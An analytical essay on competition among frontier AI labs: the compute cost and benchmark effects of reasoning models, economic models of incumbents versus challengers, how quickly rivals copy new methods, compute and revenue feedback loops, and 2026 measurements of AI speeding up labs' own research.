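Reasoning training took little extra compute at first. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Arden Berg think that o1 took less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o, its likely base. They estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about ten times as much compute in its initial training to match o1 on science and mathematics tests, though the figure could be anywhere from no increase to 100 times as much. About a tenth of the benchmarks they examined showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning training helped little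 with guessing where someone took a photograph, or with writing fiction, perhaps because a computer can't easily check a story.

According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI then built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from post-training alone. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which it far outscored.

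That jump seems to have come clearly from a new method, but reinforcement learning soon needed a lot of compute too. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it implied on a slide that it had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the model's initial training. Reinforcement learning could now double the cost of training a model, whereas it had added almost nothing to the cost of o1.

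### Whether reasoning models sped up progress

Progress on the ECI sped up around this time. Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 and fitted two connected straight lines to the record scores. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year from then until December 2025. The length of tasks that agents can complete, as measured by METR, also began growing about 40% faster in October 2024.

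The evidence that the pace changed is fairly good. When Epoch AI drew new samples from its 17 record scores, two trend lines fit better than one in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on the test. The size of the change is less certain, with a 90% range of 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

Reasoning models are the most likely main cause of the bend, because o1-mini and o1 produced the two largest steps in the record after GPT-4. However, the estimated range for the bend's date runs from March 2023 to August 19, 2024, and OpenAI released its first reasoning models on September 12, 2024, after that range ends. With so few points, a sharp rise after a slow year can make the estimated date several months too early.

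*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) gives a more pessimistic account. In its model, base models were already levelling off because scaling had become too expensive, but reasoning hid this by adding a new source of growth. Reasoning should level off too, after which progress would depend on another breakthrough. The best ECI score rose by more than 15 points between the paper's publication in February 2026 and November, so any levelling off had not yet begun. This growth is still compatible with each method eventually levelling off, since labs may have found new methods in time.

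### Better reasoning or just more of it

A reasoning model costs more to use because it writes much more before it answers. If most of its advantage comes from the extra writing, the lab is selling better answers at a higher price, and the product becomes more useful only to people whose problems justify that price.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to measure how much of a model's improvement came from training and how much came from writing longer answers. Ord used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without a long chain of thought, and assumed that its base model was the previous version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each test, Ord drew a line through the newer model's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far the older model's score fell below it. That gap is the improvement from training at equal length, and the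 rest of the improvement came from writing more.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ho and Berg had used the same two models and split the credit about evenly. They compared the older model's answers with the newer model's short answers, which were already about twice as long. Ord's correction for length improves on this but still covers only one pair of models from early 2025.

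The reasoning training was necessary for nearly the whole gain, because without it the older model could not have made good use of an answer 30 times as long. Ord's percentages show what customers have to keep paying for, but they don't mean that Anthropic could have skipped the training and used the older model with longer answers.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared how fast test scores rose overall with how fast they rose when the cost of running the test stayed the same. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the progress coincided with higher spending. On mathematics and software tests, the share was much smaller, possibly because training on checkable problems had improved the models themselves. The mathematics result seems to conflict with Ord's 92%, but Ord compared only two models, while the price study covers many models over a year and a half.

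Ord is also doubtful about future training, estimating in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that a lab needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the improvement from 100 times as much computing per answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the estimate rests mainly on a few points in OpenAI charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis. In another study, a better training method more than doubled the slope of the performance curve, so early results may be a poor guide to later models.

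The reply also argues that high prices don't last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given capability usually falls fivefold to tenfold a year. A capability that is worth the price to a few firms at launch could therefore be worth it to many more a year later, even if the best model's score doesn't improve.

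Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that models use more compute partly because people give them larger tasks. Fixing a software bug with $25 of compute costs far more than a chat answer but far less than an hour of an engineer's time. The cost per task limits usefulness only if it rises faster than what a person would charge for the same work.

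### What chat, reasoning and coding agents each needed

The three jumps in usefulness since 2022 all combined a new method with a base model that earlier scaling had made good enough. They differ in what else they needed:

| Jump | New method | Contribution of scale | What else it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, late 2022 | RLHF and training on dialogue | A base model as good as GPT-3.5 | A chat page and free access |
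| Reasoning, from late 2024 | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | A base model that sometimes solved the problems, and more compute per answer | For the wider public, a free app such as DeepSeek's |
| Coding agents, late 2025 | Probably the same training, applied to long tasks with tools | A stronger base model and far more compute per task | A program that lets the model edit files and run tests |

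The entry for coding agents is partly guesswork, because Anthropic hasn't published how it trained Opus 4.5. Labs spend heavily on practice environments to train these agents, such as a copy of a software project with tests that show whether a change works. Ho counts these environments as data, though one could equally call them part of the method.

Scale limited how early each jump could happen, but it doesn't explain why each came when it did. GPT-3.5 was on sale for about eight months before ChatGPT. Nobody outside the labs knows when they first seriously tried reasoning training, so it is hard to say how long base models had been good enough for it before OpenAI released o1.

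Studies that divide up benchmark progress are little help in explaining these dates. In Epoch AI's extended table, InstructGPT scores 105 and GPT-3.5, dated seven weeks later in March 2022, scores 119. This is one of the largest steps in the table, though the ranges for such old models are wide and overlap. The rush of new users didn't come until November, when the scores barely moved.

Coding agents show this even more clearly. Opus 4.5, the model that made Claude Code dependable, scores 149.9 in the same table. GPT-5, released more than three months earlier, scores 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, released six days before Opus 4.5, scores 154.0. If the ECI measured what programmers wanted from an agent, they should have chosen Gemini 3 Pro. Even a study that fully explained ECI scores would not have identified Opus 4.5 as a release that helped Anthropic overtake OpenAI in revenue.

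The decompositions are more informative about cost, because they estimate how much compute a lab needs to reach a given score and how quickly that amount falls. This determines how many labs can afford a base model good enough for the next product. A direct study of usefulness could use Patel and Han's design. Researchers could pair the coding programs of early and late 2025 with models from both dates, give each pair the same real software jobs, and count how many results an engineer would accept without changes. That would separate the model's contribution from the program's. Repeating the study with models that differ only in training compute or only in post-training could show how much of the model's contribution came from scale.

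## Whether a rival with a new method could take the lead

A lab with less compute than the leaders might still overtake them by finding a better method. This would require the leaders to miss the method and then be slow to copy it. Economists have long argued about whether established companies or newcomers have more reason to look for breakthroughs. It is easier to check how quickly AI labs copy each other's breakthroughs. Since 2022, rivals have released their own version of each major new method within about four months, though they sometimes took more than a year to match the original.

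### Who has more reason to innovate

In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery analysed a race between a monopolist and a challenger for the patent on a better product. They assumed that whichever company spent more on research was certain to win. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, Gilbert (2006) compares this race to an auction. The challenger will bid up to the profit it would make as a new competitor. The incumbent will bid up to the profit it would lose by sharing the market. Competition usually lowers the total profit in a market, so the incumbent is usually willing to bid more.

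Suppose the incumbent would earn 20 if it owned both the old product and the new one. If the challenger won the patent on the new product, it would earn 9 and the incumbent would still earn 5 from the old one. The challenger would therefore bid at most 9, while the incumbent would bid up to 20 − 5 = 15, so the incumbent would win the patent and remain a monopolist.

But spending more on research doesn't guarantee success. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, allowed for this and reached the opposite conclusion, that the incumbent invests less than a challenger. An incumbent that earns 10 from its old product keeps earning it until somebody makes the discovery, so part of the gain from its own discovery only replaces income it already has. Economists call this the replacement effect. It made no difference in the auction, because somebody was certain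 to win the patent and the old monopoly would end in any case.

According to Gilbert, Reinganum's result also requires the innovation to be "drastic", meaning that the old product can no longer compete with the new one. Suppose the incumbent earns 10 from the old product. The new product would earn 20 for whichever company found it first, and the old one would then earn nothing. Each company can run a research project with a 50% chance of success, and if both succeed, they are equally likely to be first. If the challenger runs its project, the incumbent can expect to earn 5 without a project and 10 with one, before subtracting the project's cost, so a project is worth 5 to it. If the incumbent runs one, a project is worth 7.5 to the challenger. If a project costs 6, only the challenger would run one.

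Here is the most that each company would pay in all four combinations, assuming in the uncertain cases that the other company also has a project:

| Outcome of research | Old product afterwards | Incumbent would pay | Challenger would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest spender wins | Still competes | 15 | 9 |
| Highest spender wins | Worthless | 20 | 20 |
| 50% chance of success | Still competes | 4.4 | 3.4 |
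| 50% chance of success | Worthless | 5 | 7.5 |

The challenger invests more than the incumbent only when research is uncertain and the new product makes the old one worthless. Gilbert notes that if the old product is a close substitute for the new one, an incumbent may invest more than twice as much as a challenger, even when research is uncertain.

Gilbert and Newbery also assumed that the winner couldn't sell the patent. Salant's *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (1982) showed that if the winner can sell it, the company that is better at research always wins the race, but either company may end up owning the patent. In AI, the equivalent is often buying the whole company. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to pay $60 billion for the coding start-up Cursor, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*. A start-up can therefore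 invent something important without becoming the leader.

### Which theory fits AI labs

AI research is uncertain, as Reinganum assumed. But a new model seldom makes the old ones worthless, and patents have done little to stop labs from using each other's methods. The leading labs aren't monopolists either. If OpenAI held back a better model to protect its income from the current one, customers could go to Anthropic. OpenAI therefore has good reason to replace its own products, and it has often done so.

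The replacement effect was probably stronger at Google before ChatGPT. Google earned most of its money from advertising, much of it beside search results, and a chatbot that answered questions directly could have reduced the number of searches. This would help explain why Google was slow to release LaMDA to the public, though fear of a chatbot saying something offensive would explain it too.

Other industries provide firmer evidence. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) studied makers of hard disk drives from 1981 to 1998. Established companies had lower costs than newcomers and strong reasons to innovate before them, but they innovated less. Their reluctance to take sales from their own older drives explained at least 57% of the difference.

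Established companies can also invest in a radical change and carry it out badly. Henderson (1993) studied makers of the machines that align patterns on computer chips in *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*. The established companies spent more than newcomers on incremental improvements, but their research on radical ones was significantly less productive than the newcomers' research. If AI labs are similar, a leader's larger budget may help it less when the method changes.

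A company that is behind also has to decide whether to keep competing. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* presents a model in which a follower drops out unless it has some way of jumping ahead, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. Gilbert describes other models in which followers spend more than the leader, because the leader can rely on what it has already learned. If the first model is right, a small start-up has little reason to copy OpenAI's approach with less money. A different approach might fail, but it could let the start-up get ahead.

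### How long new methods have stayed with their inventors

Three methods have produced large jumps in usefulness since 2022, and rivals copied all of them:

| Method | First major product | First version from a major rival | Rival about as good or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat tuning | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Claude and Google's Bard, March 2023 (under 4 months) | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 (15 months) |
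| Reasoning | o1-preview and o1-mini, September 2024 | Preview of DeepSeek's R1, November 2024 (10 weeks) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 (6 months) |
| Coding agents | Claude Code, February 2025 | Codex, April 2025 (2 months) | Codex, spring 2026 (over a year) |

The last column is rough because it compares whole products, not just the new method. To catch up in chat, for example, Anthropic had to match GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one in the original ChatGPT. The judgement about Codex comes from people who use coding agents, since no single test settles it.

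Counting from the first major product also leaves out the time rivals had to start before it. OpenAI was selling models tuned on human feedback in January 2022 and soon published a detailed account of how it made them. Google therefore had most of a year to prepare for a product like ChatGPT, and its delay had little to do with secrecy.

Coding agents are the most important case for the argument that leaders can fall suddenly. OpenAI had an agent with the same basic loop two months after Anthropic did, but Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue about a year later. Anthropic's advantage came from making its agent reliable, which took longer to match than the basic idea. So a leader can copy a rival's method almost at once and still fail to match the rival's product before customers spend heavily on it.

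### How DeepSeek caught up with o1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models and about six and a half weeks after the full version of o1. OpenAI had not published its training recipe and hid o1's full chain of thought from users. R1 still came close to o1 in mathematics and science.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, describes an earlier experimental version called R1-Zero. DeepSeek made it by training its base model, V3, with reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. The training compared 16 attempts at each question and used no human examples of how to reason. Over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. Its score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

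R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek first trained R1 on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then alternated between reinforcement learning and further training on examples, including ordinary writing. R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, but it scored 92% on ArenaHard, a test of general helpfulness, compared with R1-Zero's 54%. Much of the later work went into making existing abilities pleasant to use, as it did with ChatGPT.

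The new method seems to have cost far less than training the base model. Taboga gives DeepSeek's figures as about $294,000 for R1's reinforcement learning and $5.6 million for training V3, so the reinforcement learning was about 5% of the total. These figures leave out earlier research and failed experiments, and later analyses questioned DeepSeek's claims about its efficiency. If the proportions are even roughly right, a lab that already had a good base model could add reasoning cheaply, while a lab without one would first have to pay to train it, which is most of the cost.

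It is hard to say how much of this was copying. DeepSeek's researchers had published their group-comparison algorithm earlier in 2024, before o1 came out, so they were already working in the same direction. But V3's training text included many answers from OpenAI's models that people had posted online. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add such answers in the final part of V3's initial training, but acknowledges that V3 may have learned from them indirectly.

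A follower can catch up with one method just as the leaders begin to profit from the next. DeepSeek's R1 had caught up in reasoning, but it couldn't use tools such as a search engine or a calculator, and it was little better than V3 at software engineering. Testing code took so long that DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks. The month after R1's release, Anthropic launched Claude Code, which depended on tool use and software engineering.

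### How methods spread

The easiest way to learn a rival's method is to read its published research. Google's 2017 paper on the Transformer gave later labs the basic design of their models, and DeepSeek's paper did something similar for reasoning. Second Thoughts reports that the leading American labs now rarely publish their advances, while Chinese labs still describe many of theirs.

Staff take knowledge with them when they move, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. All eight people who wrote the Transformer paper had left Google by the end of 2023. A company can also hire people to gain this knowledge. Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and brought in its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. An experienced researcher can save a lab a lot of time just by knowing which experiments failed elsewhere, since labs seldom publish failed experiments.

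A lab can also train its own model on the answers of a rival's model, without knowing how the rival's model was made. Hiding the chain of thought makes this harder for reasoning models, because a lab can learn little from the final answer about how to reach it. Steve Newman, who wrote the Second Thoughts essay, thinks Chinese labs depend heavily on American models, either as a source of training data or as a guide to which problems are worth working on. He thinks progress in China might slow down if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down.

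A rival learns from a successful product that the method works, even without papers, new staff or useful outputs. Suppose a lab thinks a reasoning project has a 20% chance of success and would be worth 20 if it succeeded. Its expected value is 4, so the lab won't pay 6 for it. If the lab sees o1 and raises its estimate to 80%, the expected value rises to 16 and the project is worth running. Rivals can therefore avoid much of the risk that the inventor took in testing the idea.

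Some advantages spread more slowly. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) lists private data, secret methods, and improvements that work only with one company's combination of models, hardware and software. MIT researchers found large differences in efficiency between developers, which is consistent with this. But followers can eventually catch up if enough of the industry's progress is shared.

Copying alone can't put a lab in front, however. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows why with a model of a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower's monthly progress is

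own research + 0.106 × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is what the follower learns from the leader. If the leader stopped improving, this term alone would halve the gap about every six and a half months. Counting all its progress, the follower would catch up in 12 months. At first, 81% of that progress comes from the leader, but the share shrinks as the gap closes.

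Gan based these numbers on a scenario about future AI, not on measurements of real labs. The general point holds for any lab that relies on copying, since it can't copy what nobody has done yet. It needs its own research to take the lead, and if it succeeds, the old leader can start copying it.

### What money and compute bought Google, Meta and xAI

Google had the Transformer five years before ChatGPT, along with its own AI chips and a profitable business to pay for research. It released its chatbot Bard less than four months after ChatGPT, but didn't lead the ECI until March 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's launch. Its leads have been short. Google's resources let it recover from a mistake that might have ruined a smaller company, but the recovery was still slow.

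Newman judged in spring 2026 that Google still couldn't keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. In an informal survey, fewer than 1% of respondents preferred Gemini for coding. The respondents may have been unusually fond of Anthropic, but several of Google DeepMind's own engineers reportedly threatened to leave if the company made them give up Claude. Henderson's finding seems relevant because Google had plenty of researchers and computing power but had trouble using them to build the product programmers wanted.

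In August 2026, Axios reported that many of Google's best AI researchers, including its chief scientist, had left. Newman had nevertheless warned against dismissing Google. By Newman's estimate, Google had almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined, along with vast amounts of data, and billions of people already used its products.

Meta and xAI show more clearly that compute isn't enough. Newman attributes the disappointing results of Meta's Llama 4 to dysfunction and changes of leadership. xAI built two huge data centres in record time, but had so little use for the first that it handed the capacity to Anthropic, one of the labs it was trying to catch.

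Both companies then improved. Axios reports that in August xAI's Grok 4.6 scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's index and just below Claude Fable 5. Meta released much cheaper models that were competitive for their price. The two companies had spent billions of dollars on staff, data centres and acquisitions, so it is hard to tell which helped most. A Meta employee told Axios that the company still felt behind. Elon Musk predicted that the next Grok would beat every current model within weeks, but in early September OpenAI and Anthropic both released stronger models. No model from xAI or Meta has yet led the ECI.

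A company that spends heavily therefore seems able to get close to the leaders, provided it can also fix its management and keep good researchers. It is less clear that the company could take the lead, because its rivals would keep improving their models while it caught up with today's best one.

### Whether a start-up could pass everyone

A start-up has the opposite problem, since it may have a new idea but little compute. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of AMI Labs, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun founded in France in March 2026 with €890 million. The company is developing world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change, as an alternative to language models.

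The case for such companies starts with the weaknesses of current AI. Language models need far more examples than people do to learn a new skill, and they generally stop learning after training. Critics argue that scaling up won't fix this. If they are right, a system that learned quickly on the job could be worth much more to an employer than a model with higher test scores. It might also need much less data and compute, so the leaders' data centres would be less of an advantage. A start-up also has no existing product to protect and can work on one idea for years without having to release a better chatbot every few months.

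Newman accepts that a start-up could "blow past" OpenAI and Anthropic this way, but thinks those labs are at least as likely to adopt the new idea themselves. Two facts about reasoning support this view. Labs copied it quickly, and it depended on a strong base model. A new method that also needs one would immediately be more useful to the labs with the best models. The leading labs could also buy the start-up or hire its staff. Newman's argument is weaker if the new method works so differently that the leaders' models don't help. They would then have to start again, possibly with researchers whose experience was in the wrong field.

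Another argument is that new paradigms have been arriving every few years, so past trends in AI already include several. This answers people who think current AI is near its limits, who often say that further progress will need a new paradigm. If scaling stopped working, the leading labs could also move thousands of researchers and most of their computing power to the search for another approach.

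AI went through four large changes in about eight years, with the Transformer in 2017, chat tuning in 2022, reasoning in 2024 and coding agents in 2025. The versions that mattered most came from Google, then OpenAI twice, then Anthropic. Challengers did well by this count, since OpenAI was much smaller than Google in 2022 and Anthropic was smaller than OpenAI in 2025. But both already had some of the world's best language models when they made their breakthroughs, and neither was a new company with an unfamiliar approach.

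If something has never happened in *n* attempts, a simple estimate of the chance that it will happen on the next one is 1 / (*n* + 2). With four cases, that gives one in six for the next large change. This is only a guess, because four cases are very few and someone else could reasonably choose a different list. Still, the record gives little reason either to expect the next breakthrough to come from a start-up or to rule it out.

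A start-up that made the best model would still need enough computing power to serve its customers. The Chinese company Moonshot AI ran short of it in July 2026 with Kimi K3, which ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index at its release. Taboga reports that Kimi K3 was less than half as fast as the two models above it, and that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked capacity. American labs soon responded with new releases. A start-up could rent more computing power or sell its model through a cloud company, but both take time when capacity is scarce.

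A start-up with a new method would need much longer to take the lead in revenue than in capability. Suppose its run-rate is $100 million and grows tenfold a year, as Anthropic's did for several years. Even if OpenAI stopped growing, the start-up would need 2.7 years to match OpenAI's November 2026 run-rate of $50 billion. If rivals could copy its method in four months, they would have more than two years to win customers before it caught up with OpenAI.

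The start-up would have a better chance if its product became harder to leave the longer people used it. A system that learned a company's work over many months might have this effect, because a rival's equally good system would have to start from scratch. But the established labs could offer such a system too, and they already have many of the customers it would learn from.

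## Whether a leader could pull away for good

Labs would stop overtaking each other if being ahead made a lab improve faster than its rivals. This could happen in two ways. A lab's revenue can pay for more compute, which improves its models and brings in more revenue. A lab's best model can also speed up the research that produces the next one. Both were happening at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. But the same was happening at rivals, so the labs could all speed up without the leader getting further ahead.

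### Revenue and compute

In the Second Thoughts essay, Newman describes the first loop as an old pattern in the technology industry. A company succeeds early because of a strong team, a well-placed product and luck. Its success attracts investors, customers and talented staff, who make further success more likely. Newman points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had outperformed other labs for several years before AI tools could do much to speed up research, so this loop doesn't depend on those tools.

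Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, up from about 100,000 two years earlier. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's spending reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second.

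OpenAI's $50 billion is more than the roughly $35 billion of revenue it expected for the year. So revenue alone doesn't keep the loop going yet, and investors have to believe it will later.

More compute preserves a lead only if the leader's compute grows at least as fast as its rivals'. Suppose one lab has twice as much compute as another, and both quadruple theirs every year. The second lab will always have as much as the first had six months earlier. Since each tenfold increase tends to add a similar amount of capability, the gap between their models should stay about the same.

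Anthropic has less compute than OpenAI, but its compute spending has recently grown faster, about fourfold a year compared with threefold. In 2025, Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's, and at those growth rates it would match OpenAI's after about three years. The gap in electrical capacity was smaller. Anthropic had about 70% of OpenAI's capacity, according to an internal OpenAI memo, and would catch up in about 15 months at the same rates. Anthropic also passed OpenAI in revenue while it had less compute, so the lab with the most compute doesn't necessarily earn the most.

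The loop may do more to keep other companies out. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share started at 20% and grew by a third each year, it would reach 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five. Their rapid buying is probably one reason the price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in early 2026. A newcomer would have to pay these higher prices, while an established lab may have signed contracts at lower prices years earlier.

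Eventually the leading labs would be unable to increase their share of the world's compute. Their compute could then grow only as fast as the total supply, which roughly tripled in 2025. To keep quadrupling the labs' compute, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. In a shortage, the top labs' ranking might depend on how much capacity each had reserved. Newman cites an estimate that OpenAI had contracted for twice as much future capacity as Anthropic.

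### Commitments that depend on growth

Those contracts are also the main danger to a leader. EconoTimes reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases falls due in the year after September 2026. Some of the agreements require Anthropic to pay for a minimum amount of compute even if it uses less.

Whether Anthropic can afford this depends on how fast its revenue grows. Its run-rate was $81 billion at the end of October. If that changes smoothly over the following year, the result is roughly:

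| Change in run-rate over a year | Revenue for the year | Left after $70.7 billion of commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by a quarter | $70 billion | Nothing |
| Stays the same | $81 billion | $10 billion |
| Doubles | $117 billion | $46 billion |
| Rises by a quarter every three months | $131 billion | $60 billion |

Anthropic has to pay its staff and cover its other costs from whatever is left. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $5.0 billion on compute it rented at short notice. So if it stopped growing, it would probably make a large loss, even though it would still earn more than any AI lab had before 2026. If it kept growing at its recent pace, it could easily pay for the same contracts.

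Anthropic also expects its bills to grow. It expects to incur $451.6 billion in costs by the end of 2030, about $381 billion of it in the 39 months after September 2027. That averages $117 billion a year, well above its current run-rate.

Newman thinks revenue growth is unlikely to slow enough to break the loop. If it did, a struggling leader could have data centres it couldn't use profitably, and a rival could rent them much faster than it could build its own. This has already happened with xAI, a lab that was behind. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for one of xAI's data centres and part of another.

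### What the labs have measured about AI research

The second loop is newer. Until recently AI tools did too little of a lab's work to affect which lab was ahead, but both leading labs published measurements in 2026 that show rapid change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* came out in June. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) followed in September, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) covers later figures from both companies. The measurements are hard to compare because they count different things:

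| Lab and date | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | About 4 times the output | The median guess of 130 research staff, compared with having no AI |
| Anthropic, May | Claude wrote over 80% of code | Lines that went into the company's codebase |
| Anthropic, second quarter | 8 times as much code per engineer as in 2024 | Lines per day, whatever their quality |
| Anthropic, August | Claude led 26% of AI research and development | Work in which Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt, under supervision, weighted by human working time |
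| OpenAI, August | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Hours that agents ran, in units of eight |
| OpenAI, October | 46% success | Delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours and that agents finished without help |

None of these measures how fast the models improve. Suppose writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast. All the work together becomes only 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. Programmers call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic found that as Claude wrote more code, human review of it became the bottleneck.

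OpenAI's success rate doubled from 23% in March, but researchers changed which tasks they gave to agents over that time, so part of the increase may come from better choices about what to delegate. Results also varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed 75% of the time at complex coding for the systems that run models. In September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

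Choosing what to research is still harder for AI. Anthropic asked its models what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the person's 64% of the time. But for 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. A lab that let its models choose every experiment might therefore lose some of what its best people contribute.

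The evaluation organisation METR came closer to measuring the speed of progress. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and compared the company's progress on its own version of the ECI before and after October 2025. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that month, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but had no decisive evidence.

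Anthropic's view was similar but more cautious in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In an unpublished version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below twofold and called a higher figure plausible.

### When a head start grows

A lab that speeds up doesn't necessarily get further ahead. Suppose Lab A is three months ahead of Lab B, meaning B's best model is as good as A's was three months ago. If both gain 14 ECI points a year, B is 3.5 points behind.

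Now suppose a lab's research becomes twice as fast once its best model reaches a certain score. A reaches that score first and gains seven points over the next three months, while B gains 3.5 and reaches the score at which A sped up. After that, both gain 28 points a year. B is now seven points behind instead of 3.5, but still three months behind, because A gained those seven points in three months.

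The same is true for any acceleration that depends only on a lab's own capability. If *C* is a lab's capability and each lab improves at the rate

*C*′ = *f*(*C*)

then B repeats A's history three months later, however steep the curve becomes. The gap in months grows only if A has an advantage that B won't get on reaching the same level. Examples would be staff who want to work only at the top lab, or customers whose business moves from B to A because A is ahead.

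Copying works in the other direction. In Gan's model of a leader and a follower, the follower closes about a tenth of the gap each month by learning from the leader. Here is how the two labs would stand after a year under four assumptions:

| Assumption | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs keep the same speed | 3.5 | 3 |
| Each lab doubles its speed on reaching the same score | 7 | 3 |
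| Only the leader doubles its speed | 17.5 | 7.5 |
| Both keep the same speed, and the follower also copies | About 1 | Less than 1 |

With copying at that rate, a leader would have to do its own research about 45% faster than the follower just to stay three months ahead. Being ahead widens the gap only if it helps the leader more than copying helps the follower. That comparison matters more than the exact figure, because Gan's rate is hypothetical.

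A fixed lead of a few months could still become decisive if progress became fast enough. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. A rival three months behind might then be selling a product as outdated as one several years old would be today. It would match the leader's current model in three months, but the leader would have a much better one by then, so customers might never have a reason to choose the rival.

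### Whether rivals get the same speed-up

In 2026 the leading labs seemed to be speeding up together, rather than one leader speeding up alone. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress had become 1.4 times as fast when METR included models from all developers, compared with 1.9 times for Anthropic's models. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic was pulling away. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other labs' models. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the public ECI, so a year of faster progress had not given Anthropic a clear lead in capability.

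Anthropic can use its own models before release, which is one advantage that rivals can't buy. Newman notes that in spring 2026 only Anthropic's engineers could use Mythos Preview for anything other than cybersecurity work. Anthropic's researchers were using it in March, about three months before the company released Claude Fable 5. The Google DeepMind engineers who prefer Claude to Google's tools therefore had to work with a weaker model than Anthropic's engineers did. Mink argues in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that early access and large budgets for running agents could both increase a lab's lead.

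OpenAI's researchers seem to value access to frontier agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access, according to The Rundown AI. But OpenAI has its own unreleased models, so early access helps Anthropic much more against Google or a start-up than against OpenAI.

Reserving its best model for research also costs a lab the sales that would pay for compute, so the two loops conflict. If the lab sells the model, its rivals' engineers can use it too. The longer it waits to sell, the more revenue it loses and the more likely a rival is to release something as good.

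### Scarce compute and leaks

Even a lab with excellent agents needs chips to test their ideas. OpenAI said in its September report that compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks disappear. Anthropic's staff have far more new ideas and projects than the company can pursue. If agents produce ten times as many proposals but the lab can run only twice as many large experiments, most will have to wait.

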